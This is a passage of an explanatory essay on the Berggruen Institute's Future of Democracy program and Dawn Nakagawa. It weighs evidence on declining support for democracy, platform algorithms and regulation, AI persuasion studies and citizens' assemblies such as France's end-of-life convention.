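# Dawn Nakagawa and the Berggruen Institute's Future of Democracy program: digital platforms, AI and citizen participation

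## The program's origins and its account of what went wrong, 2010 to 2020

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, works on democratic reform through its Future of Democracy program, which began in 2016 and continues under the name "Renovating Democracy". The program's central idea is that an election every few years no longer gives citizens enough of a say, and that governments should add other ways for ordinary people to learn about issues, debate them and give advice. Dawn Nakagawa, now the institute's president, co-directed the program while it developed this idea.

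### The institute, Nakagawa and the program

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010. It has since opened centers in Beijing and Venice, and it publishes the magazine *Noema*. Nakagawa was its first employee. According to the Democracy & Culture Foundation's profile, *Dawn Nakagawa*, she had previously advised technology and biotechnology companies at the consultancy McKinsey and then become executive vice president of the Pacific Council on International Policy, a global affairs organization in Los Angeles. The institute's own biography, also titled *Dawn Nakagawa*, adds that she recruited a taskforce for a project on California's adaptation to climate change, and that the taskforce later became an advisory council to the state. She was the institute's executive vice president in March 2020 and later became its president.

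Nakagawa started the democracy project with Matthew Browne, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and the founder of Global Progress. From September 2016 the institute held off-the-record symposia in the United States, Canada, Britain, Spain and Italy. Smaller working groups met in London, Palo Alto, Madrid and Bellagio between March and July 2019. Their members included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the former Italian prime minister Mario Monti. Nakagawa and Browne were co-directors. The co-chairs were Gardels, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark.

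The project's main publication, the Berggruen Institute's *Renewing Democracy in the Digital Age*, came out in March 2020. Individual contributors signed the proposals in its appendix, but the main text has no byline, so its diagnosis should be attributed to the project rather than to Nakagawa. The co-chairs warned in their opening letter that the recommendations did not necessarily reflect a consensus of the participants.

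In a representative democracy, citizens elect the people who make the laws. In a direct democracy, they vote on the laws themselves, as the Swiss and Californians do in referendums and ballot initiatives. Many countries mix the two. Deliberation is informed discussion in which people weigh reasons and hear opposing views before deciding, but neither system guarantees it. Reformers who want ordinary people to deliberate often choose them by sortition, a lottery that organizers usually adjust so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen this way who study an issue, question experts and make recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum.

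Populism is a looser term. In *The Signs of Deconsolidation* (2017), the political scientists Foa and Mounk use it for politicians who blame a corrupt establishment for most problems, claim to speak for a narrowly defined "real people", and treat courts, minorities and the press as obstacles to the majority's will.

### From disruption to paralysis

The program's account begins with globalization, the loss of industrial jobs, new technology, migration and the 2008 financial crisis, which disrupted many lives in Europe and North America, some more than others. For the United States, the Berggruen Institute cites a 20 percent rise between 1980 and 2016 in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Governments then failed to respond well enough on jobs, health care, education and immigration. The program stresses this failure, arguing that today's divisions would not run so deep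 if democracies had delivered better results over the previous few decades.

People now split by age, by education, between city and countryside, and between those who feel at home anywhere and those rooted in one place, as well as between left and right. In many countries these splits have aligned with party loyalties. Churches, trade unions and scout troops, which used to bring neighbors together, have lost members or standing, and social media, in the program's view, has made the hostility worse. Politicians now risk being accused of betrayal for working with the other side, which used to earn them credit.

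In this account, divided legislatures cannot agree on action, so problems grow and deepen the division. As this cycle repeats, democracy loses legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that it is a rightful and effective way to govern. Leaders with authoritarian leanings then win office by promising to restore control, and go on to attack the institutions through which they gained power. Governments that lack trust at home also struggle to make agreements abroad, which makes migration, tax evasion and climate change harder to address.

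The loop is plausible, but most of the evidence cited for it shows separate trends, with inequality in one footnote and polarization in another. There is little evidence that one trend produced the next. The account also treats "the West" as more or less a single case, which the survey data discussed below give reason to doubt.

Little in this diagnosis was new in 2020, but the program also hypothesized, more distinctively, that democracies are breaking down partly because their institutions have not kept up with a "pent-up demand for participation and agency". The vote spread from landowning men to all adults, and countries such as Finland, Brazil and France replaced indirect presidential elections with direct ones. The program argues that each gain in voice created an appetite for more. The internet then made it easy to petition, organize and protest at any time, while people could still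 express an opinion through the formal system only every few years.

The program describes that system by borrowing from the economist Joseph Schumpeter and comparing voters to consumers. Candidates market themselves, voters "purchase" one, and little else happens until the next election. The program proposes "citizenship democracy", in which people take part between elections and accept a duty to do so for the good of the community. It expects demand for participation to grow partly because people now get customized choice everywhere else, an argument in tension with the proposal because it still treats citizens as consumers. The program concedes that wanting one's own way is different from the bargaining and compromise that shared decisions require, and that citizens would have to learn and practice those skills.

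The program's work therefore has three strands. The first is social cohesion, through civic education and national service. The second is the public square, the physical and online spaces where citizens get information and argue about common affairs. The third is institutions, where the program uses the phrase "participation without populism" to mean direct involvement filtered through bodies that inform and deliberate.

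Martin Moore of King's College London drew up the most concrete idea for social cohesion, a Youth Environment Service. People aged 18 to 25 would spend a year on work such as flood defense, cleaning rivers, planting trees or climate research, ideally alongside people they would not otherwise meet. The main text calls for mandatory citizen service, but Moore would let each jurisdiction decide whether to make it compulsory. The institute later launched a campaign for the scheme with a deliberative assembly of young people.

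None of this directly addresses globalization, technological change or the climate, as the program acknowledges. Its stated "limited ambition" is to build the capacity of citizens and institutions to manage such forces, while other projects at the institute take on inequality and climate change. This division of labor is reasonable, but if distrust began with stagnant incomes and poor public services, better ways of taking part will repair it only if they also lead to better policy. The program accepts that trust depends on results as well as procedures. It expects more legitimate governments to get better results, and much of its argument depends on that expectation.

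### The chart of people who call democracy "essential"

As evidence of falling belief in democracy, the program reprinted a *New York Times* chart, based on the work of Foa and Mounk, that had gone viral in late 2016. It shows the share of people in Sweden, Australia, the Netherlands, the United States, New Zealand and Britain who say it is "essential" to live in a democracy, by decade of birth. In all six countries, the share is much lower among younger generations. Foa and Mounk put it at 72 percent for Americans born before the Second World War and 30 percent for American millennials.

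The figures come from the World Values Survey, which puts similar questions to people in many countries every few years. Respondents rated the importance of living in a democratically governed country from 1, "not at all important", to 10, "absolutely important". Foa and Mounk counted only a 10 as "essential", a word that was not in the question.

Critics objected at once. *That viral graph about millennials' declining support for democracy* (2016), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that this method treats someone who answered 9 the same as someone who answered 1, and that fewer than 1 percent of people answered 1. When average scores are compared instead of the share of 10s, young people still score lower, but only slightly. The post also applied the chart's method to a similar question from the mid-1990s. Only about 40 percent of Americans born in the 1970s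 had "strongly" agreed then that democracy was the best system, and most of the rest had simply agreed. Counting only the first group could have caused the same alarm twenty years earlier.

A more basic problem is that a chart of birth decades does not show change over time. To measure that change, the political scientist Voeten (2017), in *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"*, used questions that the survey had repeated since the mid-1990s. Support for democracy in long-established democracies had stayed flat for two decades, above 90 percent in most of them. The United States was a partial exception because Americans under 35 had become more favorable toward strong leaders and army rule by 2011, though Voeten cautioned that this rested on one survey. In the same exchange, Alexander and Welzel (2017) found a gap of only five points between the oldest and youngest groups across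 seven democracies, at 79 and 74 percent respectively. Alexander and Welzel, like Norris in *Is Western Democracy Backsliding*, interpreted such gaps as a life-cycle effect, arguing that the young have long been more disaffected.

Foa and Mounk (2017) replied that their critics had conceded the main point. Political scientists had believed that a rich, established democracy was permanently safe because nearly all its citizens had accepted it. If support was slipping in even half of such countries, they argued, that belief needed revision. Their reply counts against that belief, but it does not answer the criticism of the chart.

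Better data have since settled part of the dispute. Age, birth year and survey date are hard to separate because any two of them fix the third. In *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally*, Claassen and Magalhães (2023) used 12 American surveys from 1995 to 2019 and a statistical model that estimates the effects of age and generation together. They found little sign that people grow more democratic as they get older. Each generation born after the 1940s supported democracy less than the one before, and millennials supported it least. The share of Americans agreeing that democracy beats any other system fell from 94 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2019. Foa and Mounk were therefore right to doubt the life-cycle reading, at least for the United States. The other six G7 countries showed no matching decline.

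European results are more mixed. De Simone, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect*, analyzed about 55,000 interviews from eight countries between 1996 and 2022 and found that support for democracy in the abstract stayed high and stable. But people mean different things by "democracy", and some who endorse it also like the idea of a leader who ignores parliament. When the researchers asked about specific liberal principles in 2025, younger people tended to score lower and more educated people scored higher.

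So the chart exaggerated a real American decline and extended it to countries where the evidence is much weaker. The corrected picture fits the program's hypothesis better than the chart did. The Berggruen Institute concluded in 2020 that citizens were frustrated with the way liberal democracy worked but were not rejecting its principles. Steady support for the idea of democracy, together with the sharp rise since 2003 that Voeten found in the share of Americans with "hardly any" confidence in Congress, roughly fits that conclusion. The contrast within the G7 is harder for the program to explain. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan also went through globalization and the financial crisis, but without a comparable loss of support for democracy, so something more local must explain the American case.

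Scholars also disagree about how much weak support endangers a democracy. Brownlee and Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), found in a century of evidence that democracies that backslid had more often survived than broken down, especially in rich countries. Mounk, in *The Danger Is Real*, called it naïve to assume that a country like the United States is virtually certain to remain a democracy.

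### Whether people want to take part

The "pent-up demand" hypothesis faces a well-known objection. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued from surveys and focus groups that most Americans do not want a larger part in politics and dislike its arguing and compromises. In their account, most Americans want a government that runs quietly in the background, led by people who are not out for themselves, and ask for more control mainly because they suspect politicians of self-interest. If this is right, new forums for participation would burden people with more of the arguing and compromises they dislike.

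Some survey evidence points the same way. Foa and Mounk cite a 2015 French poll in which two-thirds of respondents would have left "unpopular but necessary reforms" to unelected experts. Voeten found that government by experts was the most popular alternative to democracy in Western countries, well ahead of army rule.

"Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?", a 2010 paper by Michael Neblo and co-authors, tested the objection. They asked large national samples of Americans whether they would join a deliberative session, and also issued real invitations to discuss policy with a member of Congress. Many more people were willing than the stealth thesis implied, and willingness was strongest among those who tended to stay out of ordinary party politics. Mary Scudder, a political scientist at Purdue University, relies on this paper in her contribution to the 2020 report, and it is the best support the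 program has. It suggests that many people who avoid politics are avoiding the kind on offer and might accept a different kind. This is easier to reconcile with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's evidence than it first appears, since they were describing attitudes to politics as people knew it. Still, an invitation from one's own representative is unusual, and enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that people would welcome a standing duty to participate.

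Gardels's paper for the report cites a weaker source, a 2017 Pew Research Center poll in which he says 66 percent of respondents worldwide preferred a system where citizens vote directly on major issues. Pew asked people to rate several systems separately rather than choose among them, and 78 percent also called representative democracy good. Support remained high in Pew's 2023 surveys, discussed in The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy*, with 75 percent of Americans and a median of 77 percent across 24 countries rating it as good. People seem to like the idea of voting on major issues without wanting to give up representatives, but the polls don't measure how much time they would devote to such votes.

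*Renovating Democracy*, the Berggruen Institute program's current page, says that citizens "yearn for deeper connection to policy-making". Gardels was more careful in 2020. He wrote that the average citizen is too busy with work and family for constant involvement in politics, and that nothing indicates people want it. By demand for participation, he meant that people expect a fair process in which all voices are heard and whose outcome even the losing side can accept. The evidence supports this narrower claim far better than a general appetite for civic duty. It also favors sortition over frequent referendums, because a lottery requires a lot from a few people for a short time and leaves everyone else free to get on with their lives, provided they trust the result.

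## Digital platforms and AI in the 2020 report, and how its claims have held up

If most citizens take part in politics only now and then, it matters a lot where they get their information in between. In 2020 the Berggruen Institute argued that digital platforms, online services that host users' posts and use algorithms to determine who sees them, had given a voice to people whom a small editorial elite had ignored and had helped movements such as Black Lives Matter and #MeToo grow. It also described several ways that platforms harm public debate.

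Newspapers and broadcasters used to be responsible for the quality of what they published. Platforms let anyone publish without an editor, so false stories spread freely. Ranking algorithms select posts for each user largely by what holds attention, which favors posts that provoke outrage. Because every feed is different, two neighbors can get different pictures of what is happening in their own town. Hostile governments can use the tools that advertisers use to reach narrow groups to find people likely to believe a particular lie. The advertising money that once paid for local reporting has moved to companies such as Google and Facebook, which do no local reporting.

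The institute counted 1,800 American newspapers that closed or merged between 2004 and 2018. It also listed 245 closures of local dailies as American, but the article it cited for that number is about British papers. Its chart of newspaper markets suggests platforms only partly explain the decline. Between 2007 and 2009, the market shrank by 30 percent in the United States, 21 percent in Britain and 2 percent in Austria. Those were recession years, and Google operated in all three countries, so differences in how newspapers earned money probably mattered as well.

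The 2020 report was fairly careful about the political effects of platforms. It described social media and the wider media environment as "not responsible for current divisions in society", but as making those divisions worse and easier to exploit. The Berggruen Institute's *Building deliberative democracy*, a later summary of a discussion among reformers, makes the stronger claim that fragmented digital media full of misinformation "precipitated" the decline of trust in democratic institutions. On the first account, a country without these platforms would still be fighting over jobs and migration, while on the second it might have kept its trust in institutions. Nakagawa was one of 21 participants in the discussion, and the summary has no byline, so it is not evidence that her own views changed.

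The timing of the decline in trust supports the 2020 report's wording, at least for the United States. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three-quarters in the early 1960s to about a quarter by 1980, decades before Facebook existed.

### What surveys and experiments show

The institute had also helped to produce some evidence. In *Social media and the disruption of democracy* (2019), Jennifer Roberton of the research company Respondi and Matthew Browne, the program's co-director, studied how people in Britain, France and Germany get their news, what they trust and what part Facebook plays. They combined survey answers with "passive" data, collected by software that records what people do online. Citing this work, the institute reported a "strong correlation" between depression, social media use and political radicalization, but it gave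 no coefficient or sample size, so readers could not judge how strong the correlation was.

Recording people's behavior is better than asking them to estimate their own screen time, but it cannot show what causes what. Heavy use might make people depressed and radical, depressed people might spend more time online, or losing a job might lead to heavy use, depression and radicalism. A day after the study appeared, Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) made a similar point about mental health research. Comparisons between heavy and light users in that field can give conflicting results depending on how analysts divide the data.

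An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In one published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2025), people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 American election reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Some of the link between social media and low mood may therefore be causal, but this effect is far too small to support an argument about radicalization.

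Research on democracy has the same gap between correlation and cause. In *Is the global decline in democracy linked to social media?* (2022), Lewandowsky, Oswald and colleagues drew on their review of nearly 500 studies, which linked digital media to more political participation but also to populism, polarization and lower trust. According to the Max Planck Society's *Digital media*, a later replication confirmed and extended the findings, but Oswald still named "What causes what?" as the most urgent question.

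The largest experiments at first suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the experiments during the 2020 election and published the first results in 2023. One study, of more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers detected no change in polarization. In another experiment, cutting Facebook posts from like-minded sources by about a third did not change attitudes either. However, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had put emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

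*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The paper estimates that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that users kept following accounts they had started following under the algorithm. The Meta researchers could have missed such an effect because their participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years.

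This is good evidence that a platform's ranking can shift opinion, but not that it makes people more divided. Party loyalty and affective polarization (hostility toward the other party and its supporters) did not change in the X experiment.

Other researchers have changed affective polarization by targeting hostile posts directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension reordered users' feeds in batches of 35 posts, moving political posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. The experiment ran for a week with 1,256 people shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount.

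Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. The rankings reduced polarization without reducing engagement, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Of the 17,095 people who installed the study's extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on January 10. People willing to keep it for months may not be typical users.

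These results support the institute's milder claim that platforms make divisions worse, though the measured effects are small. Experiments on individual feeds cannot capture effects that reach everyone. If politicians and journalists behave differently because outrage spreads well online, that affects even people whose own feed is calm. The effect on a whole society could therefore be considerably larger than the experiments suggest.

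### A duty of care

The institute's main proposal on platforms came from William Perrin, who had worked on the idea with the Carnegie UK Trust, a British foundation. Perrin argued that platforms leave others to deal with the harm their business causes, from fraud and child abuse to disrupted elections, much as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Governments make polluters pay because they otherwise have no financial reason to stop. He wanted companies to have a legal duty to take "reasonably practicable" steps against foreseeable harm from how their services operate.

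Under this duty of care, a company would assess the risks of its service and decide how to reduce them, and an independent regulator would judge the results. The regulator would examine the design of the software, the terms of service and the resources the company put into enforcing them, but would not rule on individual posts. In one of the institute's examples, a platform would have to stop advertisers from targeting recovering addicts with harmful material.

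Perrin assumed that everything users see results from a company's decision. The institute's summary of his proposal instead attributed what users see "mostly" to their own design, with some influence from the company. If users were mainly responsible, the case for the duty would be weaker. The X experiment favors Perrin's view, because the algorithm affected even which accounts people chose to follow.

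Britain adopted much of this approach in the Online Safety Act of 2023. Parliament replaced Perrin's single general duty with narrower ones, mainly on illegal content and the protection of children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing them in 2025 and can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. The government had dropped planned duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults after critics called them a threat to free speech. The Act therefore does little about the fragmented and misleading public debate that most worried the Berggruen Institute, though it does cover some foreign interference.

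The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing that concern. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and civic discourse, and pay for independent audits. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge and transparency failures, which are easier to prove than harm to public debate.

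The main objection to both laws is that companies will delete lawful posts, because a regulator can fine them for leaving up too much but will rarely punish them for removing too much. Francis Fukuyama raised this worry in his paper for the institute, citing Germany's 2017 NetzDG law. He said the law criminalized fake news, but it penalized platforms for failing to remove material that was already illegal. Perrin replied that a regulator concerned with systems doesn't need to order deletions, and that the European Convention on Human Rights would require it to weigh free expression against harm.

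His reply works well for some measures, such as limits on ad targeting or a pause before users can forward a post, but less well for ranking. The browser extension that reduced hostility toward the other party deleted nothing, but someone first had to define partisan animosity, and a government that required such a ranking would be making that judgment about lawful political speech. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a more neutral option, a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. But the Meta and X experiments give little reason to expect that switching to a chronological feed would undo political effects that had already occurred.

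### Money for news, and the limits of antitrust

Tom Steinberg, the founder of the British civic technology group mySociety, wanted to use taxes on internet companies to pay for local journalism. The institute presented his idea as a "windfall tax" on social media companies, but Steinberg wrote that he was not arguing for higher taxes. He expected governments to raise them anyway, and wanted campaigners to start pressing for a share before all the money went to schools, hospitals and armies. He thought this might take a decade or more, and that winning public trust would be even harder because readers would suspect government propaganda, so he proposed an independent body that would publish its decisions and let the public challenge them.

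Emily Bell of Columbia University and Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund proposed a fund for public interest media, paid for by a fee on platforms' advertising revenue. News organizations could qualify by meeting standards such as fairness, transparent funding and a corrections policy. Bell and Kornbluh also saw that money would not be enough if nobody came across the articles. Governments once gave public broadcasters a share of the airwaves, but the United States cannot force a platform to carry chosen news outlets.

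They argued that a subsidy at arm's length from government protects a free press better than letting Google and Facebook choose which outlets to pay. This is persuasive if the body awarding the money is independent. But requiring "nonpartisanship" would put that body under pressure from every outlet it rejected. The fee would also give newsrooms a financial interest in the advertising business that Bell and Kornbluh blame for their decline.

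Fukuyama considered whether governments should break up the platforms instead. Since the 1980s American courts had mostly asked whether a monopoly raised prices or lowered quality, a poor test for a free service. He thought the political danger was more serious than the economic harm. A conspiracy theorist rejected by *The New York Times* can go elsewhere, but a ban by Facebook or YouTube has far greater consequences. With more competition, one company's decisions about speech would matter less, and no government official would have to make them.

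He doubted that a breakup would achieve this. People join the network their friends use, so one of the new "baby Facebooks" would probably grow until it replaced the old one. Letting users take their data to a rival would create a privacy problem, because a person's profile includes information about friends. He saw more promise in restricting takeovers of start-ups. The institute added that a few large companies might be easier to regulate than many small ones. Such cases have remained hard to win under American law. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly after buying Instagram and WhatsApp, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor.

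### Susskind on AI and government

The report's chapter on AI is by Jamie Susskind, who also wrote *Future Politics* (2018). He argued that politics depends on how people gather and share information, and that technologies from writing to the printing press have therefore changed how societies govern themselves. He expected digital systems to do so too as they became more capable, spread into everyday objects and recorded more of human life.

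Susskind's first concern was public debate. He cited estimates that automated accounts, or bots, had produced about a fifth of tweets on the 2016 American election and a third of Twitter traffic on the Brexit referendum. Such estimates are shaky; Rauchfleisch and Kaiser showed in 2020 that a popular detection tool often mistook people for bots. Susskind worried more about future bots, which he predicted would argue as well as people or better, with faces, voices and personalities built "for maximum persuasion". They could crowd citizens out of their own debates, and the most capable would probably belong to the richest interests. But he thought bots could also nudge people toward more balanced and better-informed discussion.

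People might also vote by phone on several policies a day, or lend their vote on city planning to architects they trusted. In the more distant future, Susskind imagined an AI system that knew a person's values and circumstances and voted for them thousands of times a day. He thought its supporters could plausibly call this more democratic than ticking a box every few years, but he warned that more democracy is not always better. The idea fits poorly with the rest of the institute's program, because such a system can infer what people already want from data without asking them to deliberate.

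Susskind did not object in principle to governments using software to manage traffic, check taxes or pay benefits. He replied to people who would miss the human touch that bureaucracies are often not very humane, and that he would rather be paid on time by a machine than late by a friendly but incompetent official. He was firmer about accountability. Algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a longer prison sentence exercise political power, even when a private company owns them. He saw a strong case for keeping systems out of government if nobody can explain their decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude today's large language models, whose developers cannot fully trace how they arrive at an answer. A workable version might require officials to give reasons that a citizen can check and challenge.

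Susskind ended with law enforcement. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a self-driving car may be programmed not to exceed it. He compared this to the difference between a locked door and a sign telling people not to enter. Rules in software can also change from moment to moment, depending on the weather or who the passenger is, and the companies that write the code can add their own. Susskind did not discuss what people lose when they cannot break a rule. A driver rushing someone to hospital has good reason to speed, and protesters have sometimes changed unjust laws by disobeying them.

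He ended by saying that, in his view, whether such technology helps or harms would depend on how people engineer it, who owns and controls it, and what uses the law permits. These are useful questions to ask of any system, but they do not determine which answers a democracy should accept.

### Persuasive AI since 2020

Susskind set aside general AI, by which he meant systems with consciousness and creativity or an ability to think across many fields as humans do. "We are not there yet—or even close," he wrote, and he planned for separate systems with narrow skills. That assumption is out of date, because by late 2026 a single model can hold a conversation, write software, do original mathematics and work on a task for hours. His concerns about government do not depend on whether any AI is conscious, which remains an open question.

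His forecast about persuasion has held up much better. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 900 Americans debated either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, tested chatbots during election campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points.

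The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how this works. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent, mainly because the models included more factual claims. These methods also made the claims less accurate.

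Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with a chatbot and gave it their attention, whereas a bot on a crowded platform would first have to attract it. The trials therefore show that AI can change minds in conversation, but they provide less evidence about Susskind's fear that sheer numbers of bots will drown people out. They also cast some doubt on his expectation that the richest actors would own the most persuasive machines, because Hackenburg and colleagues used the extra training to make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Rules that apply only to a few big companies would not cover anyone else who did the same.

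## From a constitutional design to citizens' assemblies in France and Los Angeles, 2020 to 2026

Even if better platforms give citizens better information, a democracy still needs a way to turn their views into law. Nathan Gardels, the institute's co-founder, took up that problem in his paper for the 2020 report. He thought that the easier it becomes to take part in politics, the more a country needs impartial bodies that check facts, hear every side and work out compromises. Without them, he expected direct democracy in the digital age to resemble social media, where good ideas are mixed with lies and abuse.

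### Gardels's second reading

Gardels's design for "participation without populism" would supply such bodies. Citizens would have reliable information and ways to put their concerns on the agenda. But before anyone voted on a proposal, people beyond the reach of parties and lobbyists would negotiate it into workable policy. Gardels borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit the rule that participants in these discussions should offer only reasons that all sides accept as relevant, so self-interest alone is not enough.

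Gardels's main device is the "second reading", a required review of a ballot measure by a deliberative body before the public votes. Legislatures review their own bills in committee, where members can catch mistakes, but initiatives get much less scrutiny. Gardels blamed this for California measures that voters passed and courts later threw out, such as Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. Proposition 8 is an odd example because its sponsors intended the ban that the courts rejected, so a review could at most have warned voters.

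California's initiative process shows how the system would work. Sponsors of an initiative for an ordinary law must collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or about 547,000 for the 2026 ballot. A 2014 state law, sponsored by the institute's Think Long Committee, requires the secretary of state to notify the legislature when a campaign reaches 25 percent of its target, or about 137,000 signatures. Legislators then hold hearings and can negotiate with the sponsors, who may withdraw the measure up to 131 days before the election.

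Gardels proposed that, at the 25 percent mark, the governor or a legislative leader could ask for a panel of citizens chosen by lot. The panel would question supporters, opponents and experts while there was still time to influence the negotiations. If the negotiations failed, the legislature could put its own alternative on the ballot, and voters could choose either version or reject both, as in Switzerland. A summary of the panel's findings would appear alongside the two versions.

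The negotiating stage has already produced laws on the minimum wage and digital privacy. It has also given companies a way to threaten the legislature. In 2018, as the Berggruen Institute recounts, soda companies backed an initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote for all local taxes. They withdrew it only after legislators agreed to a 12-year moratorium on local soda taxes. The right to offer voters an alternative would weaken such threats, and a citizens' panel could tell voters who was behind a measure, but a rich sponsor could still outspend everyone else.

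Gardels modeled the panel on one in Oregon, where randomly selected voters write a short statement for the official voter guide. In 2010 the Oregon panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 votes to 3. John Gastil and colleagues later found that reading the panel's statement made voters better informed and less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with about 57 percent of the vote, and many voters had never heard of the panel.

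Gardels also questioned whether initiatives express the will of the people. If 20 percent of registered voters turn out and a bare majority approves a measure, slightly more than 10 percent of registered voters have made law for everyone. He suggested making voting on initiatives compulsory, and he wanted any initiative that imposes a two-thirds threshold on later decisions to need two-thirds of the vote to pass.

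The arithmetic is right, but 20 percent is too low for California, where initiatives have normally appeared on November general election ballots since 2012. Even at the record low turnout for such an election, 42 percent in 2014, a bare majority would have been about 21 percent of registered voters. At that turnout, most legislators also win their seats with the votes of a minority of registered voters.

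In the long run Gardels wanted to merge California's two legislative chambers into one elected house and create a new Senate to carry out second readings. Local officials, the governor and legislative leaders would appoint experienced people to eight-year terms, and citizens selected by lottery would serve shorter ones. The Senate could propose laws, but only the elected house or the voters could approve them.

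This is the least convincing part of the design. Long terms would free senators from election campaigns, but the politicians appointing them could still reward allies, and lobbyists would have eight years to get to know the senators. The German-speaking region of Belgium, which Gardels also describes, handles the problem better. A council of 24 former assembly members chooses the topics, and eight of its members are replaced every four months. Separate assemblies with new members then write the recommendations, so nobody both chooses a topic and decides what to recommend on it.

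### What serving does to people

Nakagawa made her own case for assemblies in *Putting The Public Back In Public Policy*, which she wrote for *Noema* with Marjan Ehsassi, a fellow of the program. They argue that outsiders judge assemblies by the resulting policies and overlook how much serving changes the members.

Their main example is France's convention on the end of life. President Emmanuel Macron asked it to reconsider a law that allowed deep sedation for dying patients but not assisted suicide or euthanasia. The convention brought together 184 residents for 27 days of meetings between December 2022 and the spring of 2023. Of these, 76 percent favored legalizing assisted suicide or euthanasia under strict conditions, and 92 percent approved the final report. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 16 percent of them approved the report without supporting the change. They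 apparently thought the process had been fair, as Gardels had hoped the losing side would.

Nakagawa and Ehsassi describe a tense start, when some members refused to sit near people who disagreed with them. One member, Pascale, had not voted in years and said the government usually treated people "like sheep". Etienne Barou, a volunteer firefighter, had doubted he had anything to contribute but left feeling that he belonged. Bintou, a Muslim whose faith had shaped her views, gave more weight to humanistic arguments after listening to others.

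They also interviewed members of France's earlier convention on climate change. Thirteen of its 150 members later ran in regional elections, including four who had never voted. One of the 13, the architect William Aucant, won a seat on a regional council and compared the convention to "a slap in the face" that had woken him up.

Nakagawa and Ehsassi conclude from these stories that trust in government is an outdated measure of democracy. They argue that people will no longer put blind faith in closed institutions, so reformers should ask instead whether a government awakens people's desire to contribute. Their criticism is reasonable, since citizens can trust a bad government and have good reasons to distrust a secretive one. But their alternative barely covers people who are never invited to take part, who have to trust the lottery, the experts and the organizers. Nakagawa herself had earlier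 recommended assemblies in Los Angeles as a way of "solving some of the distrust we're seeing".

The interviews show that serving in an assembly can matter a great deal to a participant, but they don't show how often it does. People who accept an invitation to spend many weekends discussing policy may already be more inclined to enter politics than those who decline. It is striking that 13 became candidates, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have run anyway.

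Better-controlled studies give the argument some support. Gastil and colleagues compared American jurors' voting records before and after their service and found that infrequent voters who deliberated in criminal trials voted somewhat more often afterward. Another test was America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a site near Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend they discussed issues such as immigration and questioned experts and presidential candidates. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants still differed from a control group about a year later in their political engagement and in how they voted.

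These results are encouraging, though juries and a single weekend of discussion differ from a French convention. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of longer-term effects on participants and effects on everyone else. They concluded in 2023 that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative.

The small number of people who can take part is a bigger problem for the hope that assemblies can change a whole country. France has nearly 50 million registered voters. If it held a convention of 184 people every month, giving each voter one turn would take more than 20,000 years. Nakagawa and Ehsassi call for assemblies on a much larger scale, and thousands of local ones could reach many more people. But a village assembly on parking might not change its members as much as a 27-day convention on the end of life.

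### Policy, and the people outside the room

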